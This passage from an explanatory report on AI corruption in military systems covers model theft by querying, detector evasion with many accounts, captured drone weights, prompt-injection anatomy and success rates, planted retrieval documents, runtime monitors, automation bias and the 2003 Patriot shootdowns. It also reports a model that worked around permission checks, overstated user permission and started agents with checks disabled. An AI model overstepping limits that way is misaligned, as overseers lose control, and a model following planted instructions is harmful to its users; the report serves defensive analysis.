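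In the field, an accident and an attack on the hardware could look identical. If a recogniser suddenly labels everything "shed", its output does not show whether a person or a radiation particle changed a weight in the model.

### Overloading the system

An attacker who cannot change a model may still be able to keep it too busy to be useful. Suppose a server can process 50 images a second and normally receives 40. If an attacker adds 20 a second, 10 more arrive every second than the server can handle. After a minute, 600 are waiting and each new one takes 12 seconds to reach the front:

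600 / 50 = 12 seconds

During a 12-second delay, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 200 metres. The model's accuracy has not changed, but its bounding boxes now show where vehicles were 12 seconds earlier.

A language model takes longer to process a long document than a short one, so a few very long documents can burden a server as much as many ordinary requests. The server's owners can limit how much each user can send, reserve capacity for urgent work or discard old video frames. Discarding frames keeps the picture current, but the software may then miss a vehicle that appears only briefly.

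Repeated crashes have a similar effect. Lin and colleagues note that a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes to recover from the kind of error that *GPUThor* causes. If a GPU worked for an hour between crashes and then needed 20 minutes to restart, it would be out of use a quarter of the time.

### Captured drones

An attack drone must carry its model on board to keep working when jamming cuts the radio link, so every flight takes a copy of the weights into enemy territory. The explosion of the warhead destroys most copies, but some drones run out of power, lose their way or fail to explode. The enemy needs only one intact copy. If an army launches 1,000 drones with the same model and 1% come down intact, the enemy gets ten.

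Encryption protects a drone's model weights less well than it protects the data on a laptop, because the drone has to decrypt them in flight without anyone typing a password, so the key must be on board. Designers can store the key in a tamper-resistant chip, or load the weights into memory that loses its contents when the power fails. These measures make the weights take more time and effort to recover, which may be enough if the developers replace the model every few weeks.

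Both sides in Ukraine collect and dismantle each other's drones. CSIS reported that Ukrainian analysts who examined captured Russian V2U drones found computing power suitable for AI software. Engineers can infer from such hardware what kind of model the drone could run. There appears to be no public account of either side recovering a working model from a drone, running it and using the results against the enemy. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an army that had done so would keep it secret so that its opponent kept using the same model.

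### Copying a model by querying it

Someone who can send pictures to a model and read its answers may be able to copy it without touching the device. This is easiest with a linear model, whose score is a fixed number b plus each pixel's brightness times its weight:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀,₀₀₀x₁₀,₀₀₀

The model returns b for an all-black picture. For a picture with only the first pixel white, it returns b + w₁, and subtracting b gives the first weight. By repeating this for each remaining pixel, the attacker learns the whole model after 10,001 pictures.

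A neural network is too complicated for this subtraction, so attackers usually imitate it. They send it many pictures, record its answers and train their own network to give the same answers. The copy's weights will differ from the original's, but its behaviour may be close. The same approach works with language models, whose answers can be used to train a rival model.

Model inversion uses a model's answers to learn about its training data. The attacker starts with a meaningless picture and keeps adjusting it to raise the score for one label, until it resembles what the model learned. A 2015 experiment recovered recognisable faces from a face-recognition model this way. A related method, membership inference, tests whether a particular picture was in the training set. It works because models often give higher scores to pictures they were trained on. An enemy could use it to learn which of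 its vehicles the other side has photographed, and perhaps from which angle.

Defenders often look for such attacks by monitoring each user for unusual queries. In *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested this defence against an attacker with many accounts. The researchers, most of them at the defence company Thales, trained a model to recognise handwritten digits and protected it with PRADA, a well-known detector. PRADA compares the pattern of a client's queries with normal use, and in this test it needed at least 50 queries from a client to do so.

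The attack needed 2,500 queries. Spread over 400 clients, that is about six each, so PRADA never started its test on any of them.

| Attack and defence | Precision of alarms | Share of attack queries detected |
|---|---|---|
| One client, each client judged separately | 100% | 46.2% |
| 400 clients, each judged separately | No correct alarms | 0% |
| 400 clients, all judged together | 100% | 83.1% |
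| 400 clients, all judged together, 99% of queries harmless | 1.0% | 99.3% |

Judging all the clients together solved the problem until the attackers hid their queries among harmless ones. PRADA could then no longer tell the two kinds apart, despite the 99.3% in the last row. Its precision was 1%, the same as that of a detector that raised an alarm at every query, because only 1% of the queries belonged to the attack.

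The experiment shows that a defence against one client can fail completely against 400. It is weaker evidence of how easily an enemy could steal a military model. Handwritten digits are far simpler than vehicles seen from the air, so stealing a vehicle recogniser would probably take many more queries. Hiding 2,500 queries among 99 times as many harmless ones means sending about 250,000 in total. The attacker also needs 400 accounts on a network that the military controls. An enemy usually cannot query a drone except by watching what it attacks.

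The threat is more realistic for a model that many people share, such as an intrusion detector or a translation service for several allied armies. Schwarzer and colleagues were considering NATO's connected networks, where a state could take over many legitimate accounts.

### Preparing attacks on a stolen copy

An attacker with a copy of its opponent's recognition model can practise against it before battle. An army could, for example, paint trucks in 20 patterns, film them with its own drone and count how many the copy detects. If one pattern cut the share of trucks detected from 70% to 40%, the army could paint its whole fleet that way. Without a copy, it would have to try the patterns in battle and guess from its losses which ones worked.

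The attacker can also use the copy's gradients to calculate an attack pattern. The copy is less of an advantage if the attack already works without it. Attacks often transfer between models, as they did in RAND's test on a small image classifier.

A captured drone is more useful to an attacker than a copy of its model made from queries, because it contains the exact weights, the software that shrinks each frame and the threshold for drawing a box around an object. An attacker who has poisoned the training data normally can't tell whether the backdoor survived, but with a captured drone they can hold the trigger in front of the camera and see.

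The owners of the original model see none of this preparation, including the odd queries and failed attempts, and may learn of the theft only when their drones begin to miss trucks. After losing a drone intact, they can assume its model has been stolen and retrain it. They can also give different models to different units so that one capture exposes only part of the fleet. Transferability limits the benefit of both measures, because a pattern that fools the stolen model may also fool a retrained or different one.

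### Zero trust

The Pentagon's main defense against intrusion is called zero trust. On older networks, anyone who got past the initial check could reach most of the system. Under zero trust, software checks every request separately, even from inside the network, looking at who is making it, from which device and for what.

Stanton named the main parts in November 2026, according to Harper's *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (2026). Microsegmentation divides the network into many small areas with controls between them. Policy enforcement points allow or refuse each request. Defenders also need full visibility of what data is moving where. The Pentagon and the armed services have set themselves a deadline of September 2027, the end of fiscal 2027, to reach what they call the "target level".

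If an intruder steals the password of an analyst who works with the vehicle recogniser, an older network might let the intruder move from the analyst's computer to the server that holds the weights. Under zero trust, the analyst's account may be allowed to read detections but not to change the model, so the gate blocks and records any attempt to change it. Controls like these would address Chiulli's complaints that the Army could not limit what NGC2's users saw or track what they did.

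The approach is hard to run. Stanton said that configuring all these controls is "non-trivial", and that expecting a command to manage them without training is "a dream". A misconfigured gate can also refuse a legitimate request during a battle. Stanton wants to automate network changes because AI-driven attacks move so quickly, but in September he said he could not accept an AI agent making a change he did not understand, because it might cut off an infantryman's radio under fire. Defensive agents can also be attacked. An Army official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) warned that a network full of vulnerable agents would be worse off than before.

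In early December the Pentagon was extending its cybersecurity effort to weapon systems and the technology that operates physical equipment, according to Military Times' *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (2026). Better access controls on these systems would help against only some of the dangers to an AI component.

| Danger | What zero trust can do |
|---|---|
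| Stolen password | Limit what the intruder can reach |
| Malicious library | Stop it from contacting other computers, but not from altering the model it runs beside |
| Copying by queries | Make 400 false accounts harder to get |
| Poisoned images from an authorised labeller | Record who supplied them |
| Captured drone | Block the drone from the network, but not recover its weights |
| Bit flipped by radiation | Nothing |
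| Striped truck | Nothing |

The striped truck passes every check because the data is authentic, but the recogniser may still miss it. The camera is genuine, the link is encrypted, and the picture arrives exactly as the camera recorded it. The account requesting the picture has permission to see it, and the recogniser's weights match their signature.

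## False answers and planted instructions in language models

When a staff officer asks a language model to summarise a captured document, a sentence that the enemy planted in the document can change the summary even if the file is genuine, the network is secure and the model is unaltered. Checks on the file, network and model may therefore miss it.

A language model's mistakes are harder to count than those of a drone recogniser, which gives each answer as a box with a label. A language model can accept and write almost any text. Two correct summaries of the same report may have no sentence in common, while a wrong summary may differ from a correct one by a single "not". Many language models also work as agents, meaning that other software lets them search files, send email or run commands, so a mistake can become an action before anyone has read it.

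### GenAI.mil and other military uses

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial language models, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). About 3 million military and civilian workers have access, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (2026).

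Published figures for the use of GenAI.mil conflict. A Pentagon official said on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used the portal and about half a million used it almost every day, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026). Two days later, Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) gave a weekly figure higher than the official's total. The 1.7 million figure may have been out of date, since the opinion article *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026) had already used it on 7 September.

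Much of the work is routine. A Pentagon task force uses the portal to streamline office work for units such as the 82nd Airborne Division, according to Collins's *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (2026). By April, staff had built 100,000 agents on it. Other uses are closer to combat. Claude reportedly helped identify points of interest within Maven. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that an Army task force has "mapped out" an entire network-defence team of agents.

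On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Reuters reported in October 2025 that procurement notices from China's army mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though such notices show only what the army wants to buy.

### Invented answers

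A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. Suppose a logistics officer asks how much weight a bridge can carry, and the model's training text never mentioned that bridge but contained thousands of sentences about others. The model might therefore give "70 tonnes" a probability of 35%, "40 tonnes" 30% and "50 tonnes" 20%, and leave little for "I don't know". It then writes that the bridge can carry 70 tonnes, in the same confident prose it would use for a figure from an engineer's survey.

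Those percentages show how likely each word is to come next, not how strong the bridge is, and the officer normally doesn't see them. If the real limit is 40 tonnes, a 65-tonne tank could bring the bridge down.

No enemy caused this error, and nothing in the system broke. It can still count as AI corruption, but only if the model's performance has fallen below its baseline. A model that invents 5 answers in 100 when the army buys it, and still invents 5 in 100 a year later, is at its baseline. If it invents 20 in 100 once officers start asking about minor bridges in a war zone, the change in questions, called distribution shift, has corrupted its results.

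Error rates in public tests vary widely. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, an April 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. When the questions concerned things that do not exist, the rate reached 94%. A military analyst might ask such a question about a brigade that exists only in the enemy's false radio traffic. Developers have since replaced the models in that benchmark, so its percentages are weak evidence of the error rates of current models.

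More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September. Anthropic asked the model factual questions that it had to answer without looking anything up. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than the earlier Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

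Invented figures show why a net score can hide this change. Suppose each model receives 100 questions, and the score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones:

older model: 60 right, 15 wrong, 25 declined, so 60 − 15 = 45

newer model: 68 right, 24 wrong, 8 declined, so 68 − 24 = 44

The scores are almost equal, but the officer with the tank would be safer with the older model. When it gives no answer, the officer has to telephone an engineer, which takes a few minutes, whereas a wrong answer could get the crew killed. The newer model is like a recogniser with a lower threshold, which finds more trucks but also labels more sheds as trucks.

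Neither test used military questions, and GenAI.mil offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, not Claude. No public 2026 figure appears to exist for how often the portal's models invent military facts. The officer can reduce the risk by uploading the bridge survey, which gives the model the right number. But an agent can still answer as if it had read the file when it never opened it. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to invent inputs this way or to claim it had finished a task when it hadn't.

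People also have to notice the error. Kane and Chaudhry warn that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates and ranked targets may encourage operators to defer to the software. The danger also exists in office work. Hale's *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (2026) describes officials using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress. An invented figure in such a report could mislead the people who oversee the armed forces.

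### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in its input, exploits a weakness that *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes with a short formula:

output = F(p ‖ d)

F is the model, p is the user's request, d is the outside text, and ‖ means that software joins the two texts end to end. The model therefore receives one sequence of words. Developers train it to obey p and treat d as information, and it usually does. But d can also contain instructions, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell whether an instruction came from the user.

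McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, divides an attack into seven components. An imaginary case illustrates three of them. The enemy publishes a notice about road closures on a local government website, and this notice is the carrier. A brigade's AI agent finds and downloads the notice while searching the web for a convoy route, and that search is the delivery vector. The concealment is white text on a white background, which hides the enemy's instructions from a person reading the notice but not from the agent.

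The hidden text opens with a line that makes the notice appear to have ended, which McHugh calls a context break. The next part is written as if it came from brigade headquarters, to give it more authority (privilege escalation). The payload is an instruction to enter the convoy's departure time in a comment form on the website, which serves as the return channel through which the enemy learns the time. An attack that only alters the agent's summary would not need a return channel.

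Planted instructions can take many forms, including those listed in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), which are orders to ignore earlier instructions, formatting tricks and text that imitates previous turns of the conversation. As the paper's title indicates, defences often learn to recognise such surface patterns, so an attacker may get past them by rewording the text.

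The officer may never notice a successful attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an agent to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message contains instructions to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the user receives a summary with no sign that anything is missing. The agent's log of actions would reveal the attack, but such logs are often too long and complicated for people to check.

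### Planted documents and false claims

Many military assistants need information that was not in their training data, so their software retrieves it from a document collection. The software splits the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts an officer's question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and adds them to the request.

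An enemy who can guess the officer's question can write a passage that closely resembles it. If the engineers' survey scores 0.7 for similarity and a planted passage that repeats the question scores 0.9, the planted passage ranks first. Unlike poisoned training data, the planted passage does not change the model's weights, so it works only when the software retrieves it, and deleting the document that contains it ends the attack.

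The planted passage may contain only a false claim, with no instruction. It might state that engineers have strengthened the bridge to carry 70 tonnes. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), which examines attacks on investigators who use AI to read seized files, describes such claims as largely invisible to current defences. One detector, DataSentinel, gives a test model an instruction, adds the suspect document and raises an alarm if the model stops following the instruction. A false claim gives the model no competing instruction, so DataSentinel raises no alarm.

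False claims do not always mislead a model. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites a 2026 experiment by Thornton in which planted comments claiming that code had already been audited did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models reviewing it. But those models could examine the code itself, whereas a model reading about a distant bridge may have nothing to check a claim against.

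The forensic study is also the closest published work to an intelligence task, since forensic and intelligence analysts both read material that an opponent may have written. No one appears to have published measurements of prompt injection against a military or intelligence system.

### Success rates against leading models

The company Gray Swan AI organised a large public competition with AI developers and the British and US governments' AI institutes, offering $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, hid it from the user.

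Some attacks succeeded against every model. They worked in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. One attack template told the model that it was in a simulation with a special control panel. With only small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

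Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit for attacks with a single message. Contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to cause, whereas an enemy would have to guess what a brigade's agent was doing. But an agent may read thousands of outside texts a day, so even a low rate can produce many failures. If an enemy sent an email with planted instructions to 10,000 staff and it worked on 0.5% of their agents, 50 agents would follow the instructions.

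Gray Swan later tested newer models on 1,804 attacks chosen because they worked against several models. According to Anthropic's system card, an attacker given 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash and between 24% and 53% against most models from other companies. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, although an outside company ran the test. The protections also differed, as the Claude models had their standard filters but no special defences against prompt injection, and it is unclear what safeguards the other companies' models had.

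Anthropic warns that a fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, so it also reports results from Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks with practice. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. The table shows the results with and without probes, which check outside text for planted instructions before the model acts on it.

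| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 resisted 99.9% of single attempts in the test with fixed attacks but only about 91% in this one. The probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, yet a persistent attacker still succeeded in almost half the scenarios. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the three models, though it is not the most capable, so an army cannot assume that the best model for its work is also the hardest to deceive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of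 Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test.

Vulnerability also varied between scenarios. In each of nine scenarios, all 200 attempts on Fable 5.1 without probes failed. If every attempt had an independent 9.26% chance of success, the odds of 200 failures in one scenario would be less than one in 100 million. Some tasks are therefore much easier to attack than others, and a brigade can learn little about its own agent from an average rate.

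An attack's chance of success also depends on how the agent works. VentureBeat reports that an attack on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### Military incidents and civilian ones

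There is no publicly documented case of prompt injection against a military language model. According to the opinion article on the Pentagon's AI rush, GenAI.mil had suffered no catastrophic breach by September 2026. No published evidence shows that a model's invented answer led to a strike.

The known cases are civilian. McHugh analyses EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email that made Copilot leak information from the recipient's files, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and nobody is known to have used it against a customer.

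McHugh also examines a real attacker's malware, which contained text meant to influence any AI model that analysed it. This is only one sample, and McHugh describes the text as an attempt. The sample is relevant to the US Army's planned team of network-defence agents because those agents would have to inspect hostile files.

The military risk is therefore an inference, though a fairly strong one. GenAI.mil uses models from the same companies whose products failed in the competition, and planted text works the same way whoever owns the computer. The success rate is harder to infer because it depends on the version of the model, its safeguards and the task. The absence of known cases is little evidence either way, since a well-designed attack leaves no trace in the answer the user sees.

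An enemy may also benefit from what staff type into the portal. The opinion article cites research that people often tell a chatbot more than they would tell a person. It also reports a warning from Pentagon officials that a model could produce classified information by combining unclassified facts from its training data.

### Restricted networks, limited permissions and human approval

Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work. The GenAI.mil portal may handle sensitive unclassified information but holds no secret files, so an attacker who took over an agent there could not make it reveal any. The Pentagon plans to extend the same kind of models to its secret and top-secret networks, where that protection would no longer apply.

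A classified network with no internet connection also prevents the brigade's agent from downloading the enemy's notice or entering the departure time in the form. But staff bring outside text onto such networks all the time. Intelligence analysts read intercepted messages and captured documents because the enemy wrote them. The enemy could still hide an instruction in one of these to leave a unit out of the model's summary.

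Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the harm a planted instruction can do. Anthropic says an agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user. The brigade could let one agent read web pages without access to the convoy's plans, and another use the plans without access to the web. Under a stricter design, the first agent could pass on only a number or a choice from a fixed list, such as "open" or "closed". This would stop it from passing on a hidden instruction, but it could still pass on a false weight limit.

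Separate software has to enforce these limits, because an agent might not follow them. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. No attacker was involved, and the model took these steps to finish the user's task.

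Developers can also mark outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites a 2024 test in which this reduced the success rate of attacks from more than 50% to less than 2%. But an attacker who learns the marking scheme can imitate it, so an army has to keep the scheme secret.

Human approval works best when the harmful action looks harmful. An officer will probably refuse an agent's request to send a departure time to an unknown website, but may readily approve a request to mark 30 emails as read, even if one of them contains a warning. If the agent asks for approval 200 times a day, the officer will have little time to think about each request.

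Approval also covers only actions, so it does not screen the information an officer receives. The officer gets the false weight limit as an ordinary answer and has nothing to approve until the tanks are ready to cross. By then the officer should have opened the engineers' survey or sent someone to look at the bridge.

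## Noticing corruption during a mission: monitors and operators

An officer who doubts a model's figure for a bridge can send someone to look at the bridge, but the operator of an attack drone may have only a few seconds to question the box a model has drawn around a truck. Any warning in that time must come from the operator or from a runtime monitor, a separate check that runs beside the AI component and raises an alarm or takes over when something looks wrong.

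### What monitors check

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) starts from the conditions in which designers have shown a system to be safe. Its example is a car built for Europe that reads road signs. A Chinese sign lies outside those conditions, while a rare European sign lies inside them but may appear in too few training images. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the images do include. A monitor that compares new pictures with the training images can flag the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one. It will probably pass the sign that the model failed to learn, because that sign resembles the training images.

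Other monitors check different things, and each has its own blind spot.

| Monitor | What it takes in | What it computes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | The image, or numbers from inside the network | Distance from the training images | Familiar-looking images that the model gets wrong |
| Uncertainty | Answers from several models | How much the answers differ | Mistakes that all the models share |
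| Agreement between sensors | Readings from two kinds of sensor | Whether both fit the same object | Conditions that degrade both sensors |
| Fixed limits | The system's output | Whether speed, height or position is within set bounds | Wrong answers that are plausible |

A check on unfamiliar inputs could catch the combine harvester that scored 0.94 as a "truck". Suppose the network describes each object with two numbers, one for wheel size and one for the boxiness of the cab. The trucks in the training images cluster around (4, 4), and 99% of them lie within a distance of 2. The harvester is at (7, 8):

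√((7 − 4)² + (8 − 4)²) = 5

The distance is well over the cut-off of 2, so the monitor raises an alarm despite the high score. Real networks use hundreds of such numbers, and most have no simple meaning. The cut-off also causes false alarms, since one genuine truck in 100 lies beyond it.

The same check can miss a striped truck. A truck 60 pixels long and 30 high covers less than 1% of a 640-by-360 frame, so the frame as a whole still looks ordinary. The monitor could instead check only the boxes that the recogniser draws around objects, but then it would not check a truck that the recogniser had missed.

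Developers can measure uncertainty by training several models separately and comparing their outputs. If five models score an object 0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, the average is 0.54. The wide spread is a reason for an alarm, even though five scores between 0.52 and 0.56 could have the same average. The National Academies committee wanted Air Force models to report their own uncertainty or to have external monitors. Running five models takes about five times the computing power, which a small drone may not have. And if the developers trained all five on summer images, the models may give similar scores in snow and still be wrong.

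Comparing sensors works when the enemy or the weather affects one more than the other. A thermal camera can expose a bomber painted on tarmac because its image doesn't match the visible-light camera's, but a real bomber with cold engines could cause the same mismatch. Fog can degrade both cameras so that neither detects anything, which leaves no mismatch to notice.

Fixed limits are the simplest check. The committee described a watchdog program that compares an AI system's output with preset limits and takes control if the system exceeds them. For a drone, these might be a minimum height and a boundary on the map. The check needs no training data, so it works equally well in any season, but it cannot detect that a drone is attacking the wrong truck inside the boundary.

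There appear to be no published detection rates for runtime monitors on military recognisers. The closest recent figures are for Anthropic's language-model probes, which cut successful prompt injections by 70% to 85%. Text and drone video are too different for these rates to apply to military recognisers.

### Six false alarms a minute

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but a monitor that checks ten frames a second makes 600 checks a minute:

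600 × 0.01 = 6 false alarms a minute

That is 360 false alarms an hour. Reducing them to one an hour would require a rate of 1 in 36,000 frames, or about 0.003%. Developers can lower the rate by raising the monitor's threshold, but the monitor then misses more real problems.

Most alarms are also wrong if real problems are rare. Suppose something corrupts the recogniser's output for 10 seconds in an hour's flight, which is 100 frames, and the monitor flags 90% of them. It also flags 1% of the other 35,900 frames:

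90 / (90 + 359) ≈ 20%

Four out of five flagged frames are therefore false alarms, even though the monitor caught nearly all of the real problem.

Software can wait for three flagged frames in a row before it alerts anyone, which delays the alert by 0.3 seconds. This prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors in different frames were independent, because false alarms tend to cluster, as a patch's successes do on video. With independent errors, the operator would get one false alarm in about 28 hours. If an odd shadow instead sets off the monitor for two seconds at a time, the 360 false flags an hour come in 18 bursts of 20 frames, and every burst passes the three-frame test, so the operator gets 18 false alarms an hour.

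An operator who gets that many warnings will probably start to ignore them. Even an accurate warning is useless if people skip it, as commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability justifies. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an operator overlooks a truck that the system did not mark with a box. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, such as a box labelled "truck" around a school bus.

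The opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is better than their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

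More reliable software can make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has checked 500 correct boxes has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one, which helps an enemy who can cause a rare error at a chosen moment.

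*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, Russia and China. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each of ten partly or completely obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

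People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, those with a moderate background in AI switched most often. The figures below are the probabilities of switching that the researchers' model predicted.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
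| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI are slightly averse to it, that a little knowledge makes them overconfident in it, and that a lot of knowledge corrects this. People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round wrong switched their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

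Switching is an imperfect measure of bias because it includes people who accepted good advice. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the 5 practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help. The advice was right only about half the time, but participants weren't told this. It would have contradicted about half of their answers, so if they switched only when contradicted, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements. A more direct sign of good judgement is whether a switch corrected a mistake. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of AI-prompted switches that did so rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

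In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to distorted judgement, and their trust in the algorithm was closer to what it deserved. The researchers suggest that military education, which at West Point includes AI, may be the reason, but say they cannot prove it.

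Another possible reason is that the cadets had more practice with AI, since the public took the survey at least two years earlier and chatbots spread widely in between. The result is encouraging about future officers' attitudes. But because the cadets were answering an online questionnaire for a small amount of course credit, it is weaker evidence of how a tired crew would behave with a missile apparently on its way.

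### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews faced that situation during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot had failed to fire at a real missile in 1991, and during the invasion Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The system classified objects with programmed rules rather than a trained model, so these cases are evidence about operators and automation, not neural networks.

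In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification request, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code. They received no answer and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

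US Central Command found that the aircraft's transponder, the device that should have replied, had failed. It also concluded that the battery's crew had followed procedure and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), also thought the transponder had a fault, but listed many other causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery had not loaded a second set of identification codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew could communicate only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the air traffic around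 them.

The British inquiry also found that the Army had trained crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". This crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lt. Nathan White. Two batteries had each reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The second report probably made the first look more reliable, but if both computers applied the same rules to the same aircraft, their agreement was poor evidence of a missile. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the public waited more than 20 months for the investigation's findings because the head of Central Command had asked for a review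 of them.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out how rare real targets were. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the computer had misidentified just one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false targets in addition to the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the targets it identified as missiles would have been aircraft.

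Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units (18%) hit allied aircraft. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation" and asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain it. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calls this automation bias but traces it to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified objects. Developers did not fully correct this, and crews' training, which consisted largely of routine drills, never covered it. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

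Automation bias only partly explains the Tornado case. The Patriot crew did look for evidence against the computer's classification by sending an identification request, but the Tornado's failed transponder gave them none. They could have waited, but their training and the rules of engagement encouraged them to fire. There is therefore stronger evidence that the organisation trusted the Patriot too much than that these operators were careless.

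### Attacks on people and AI together

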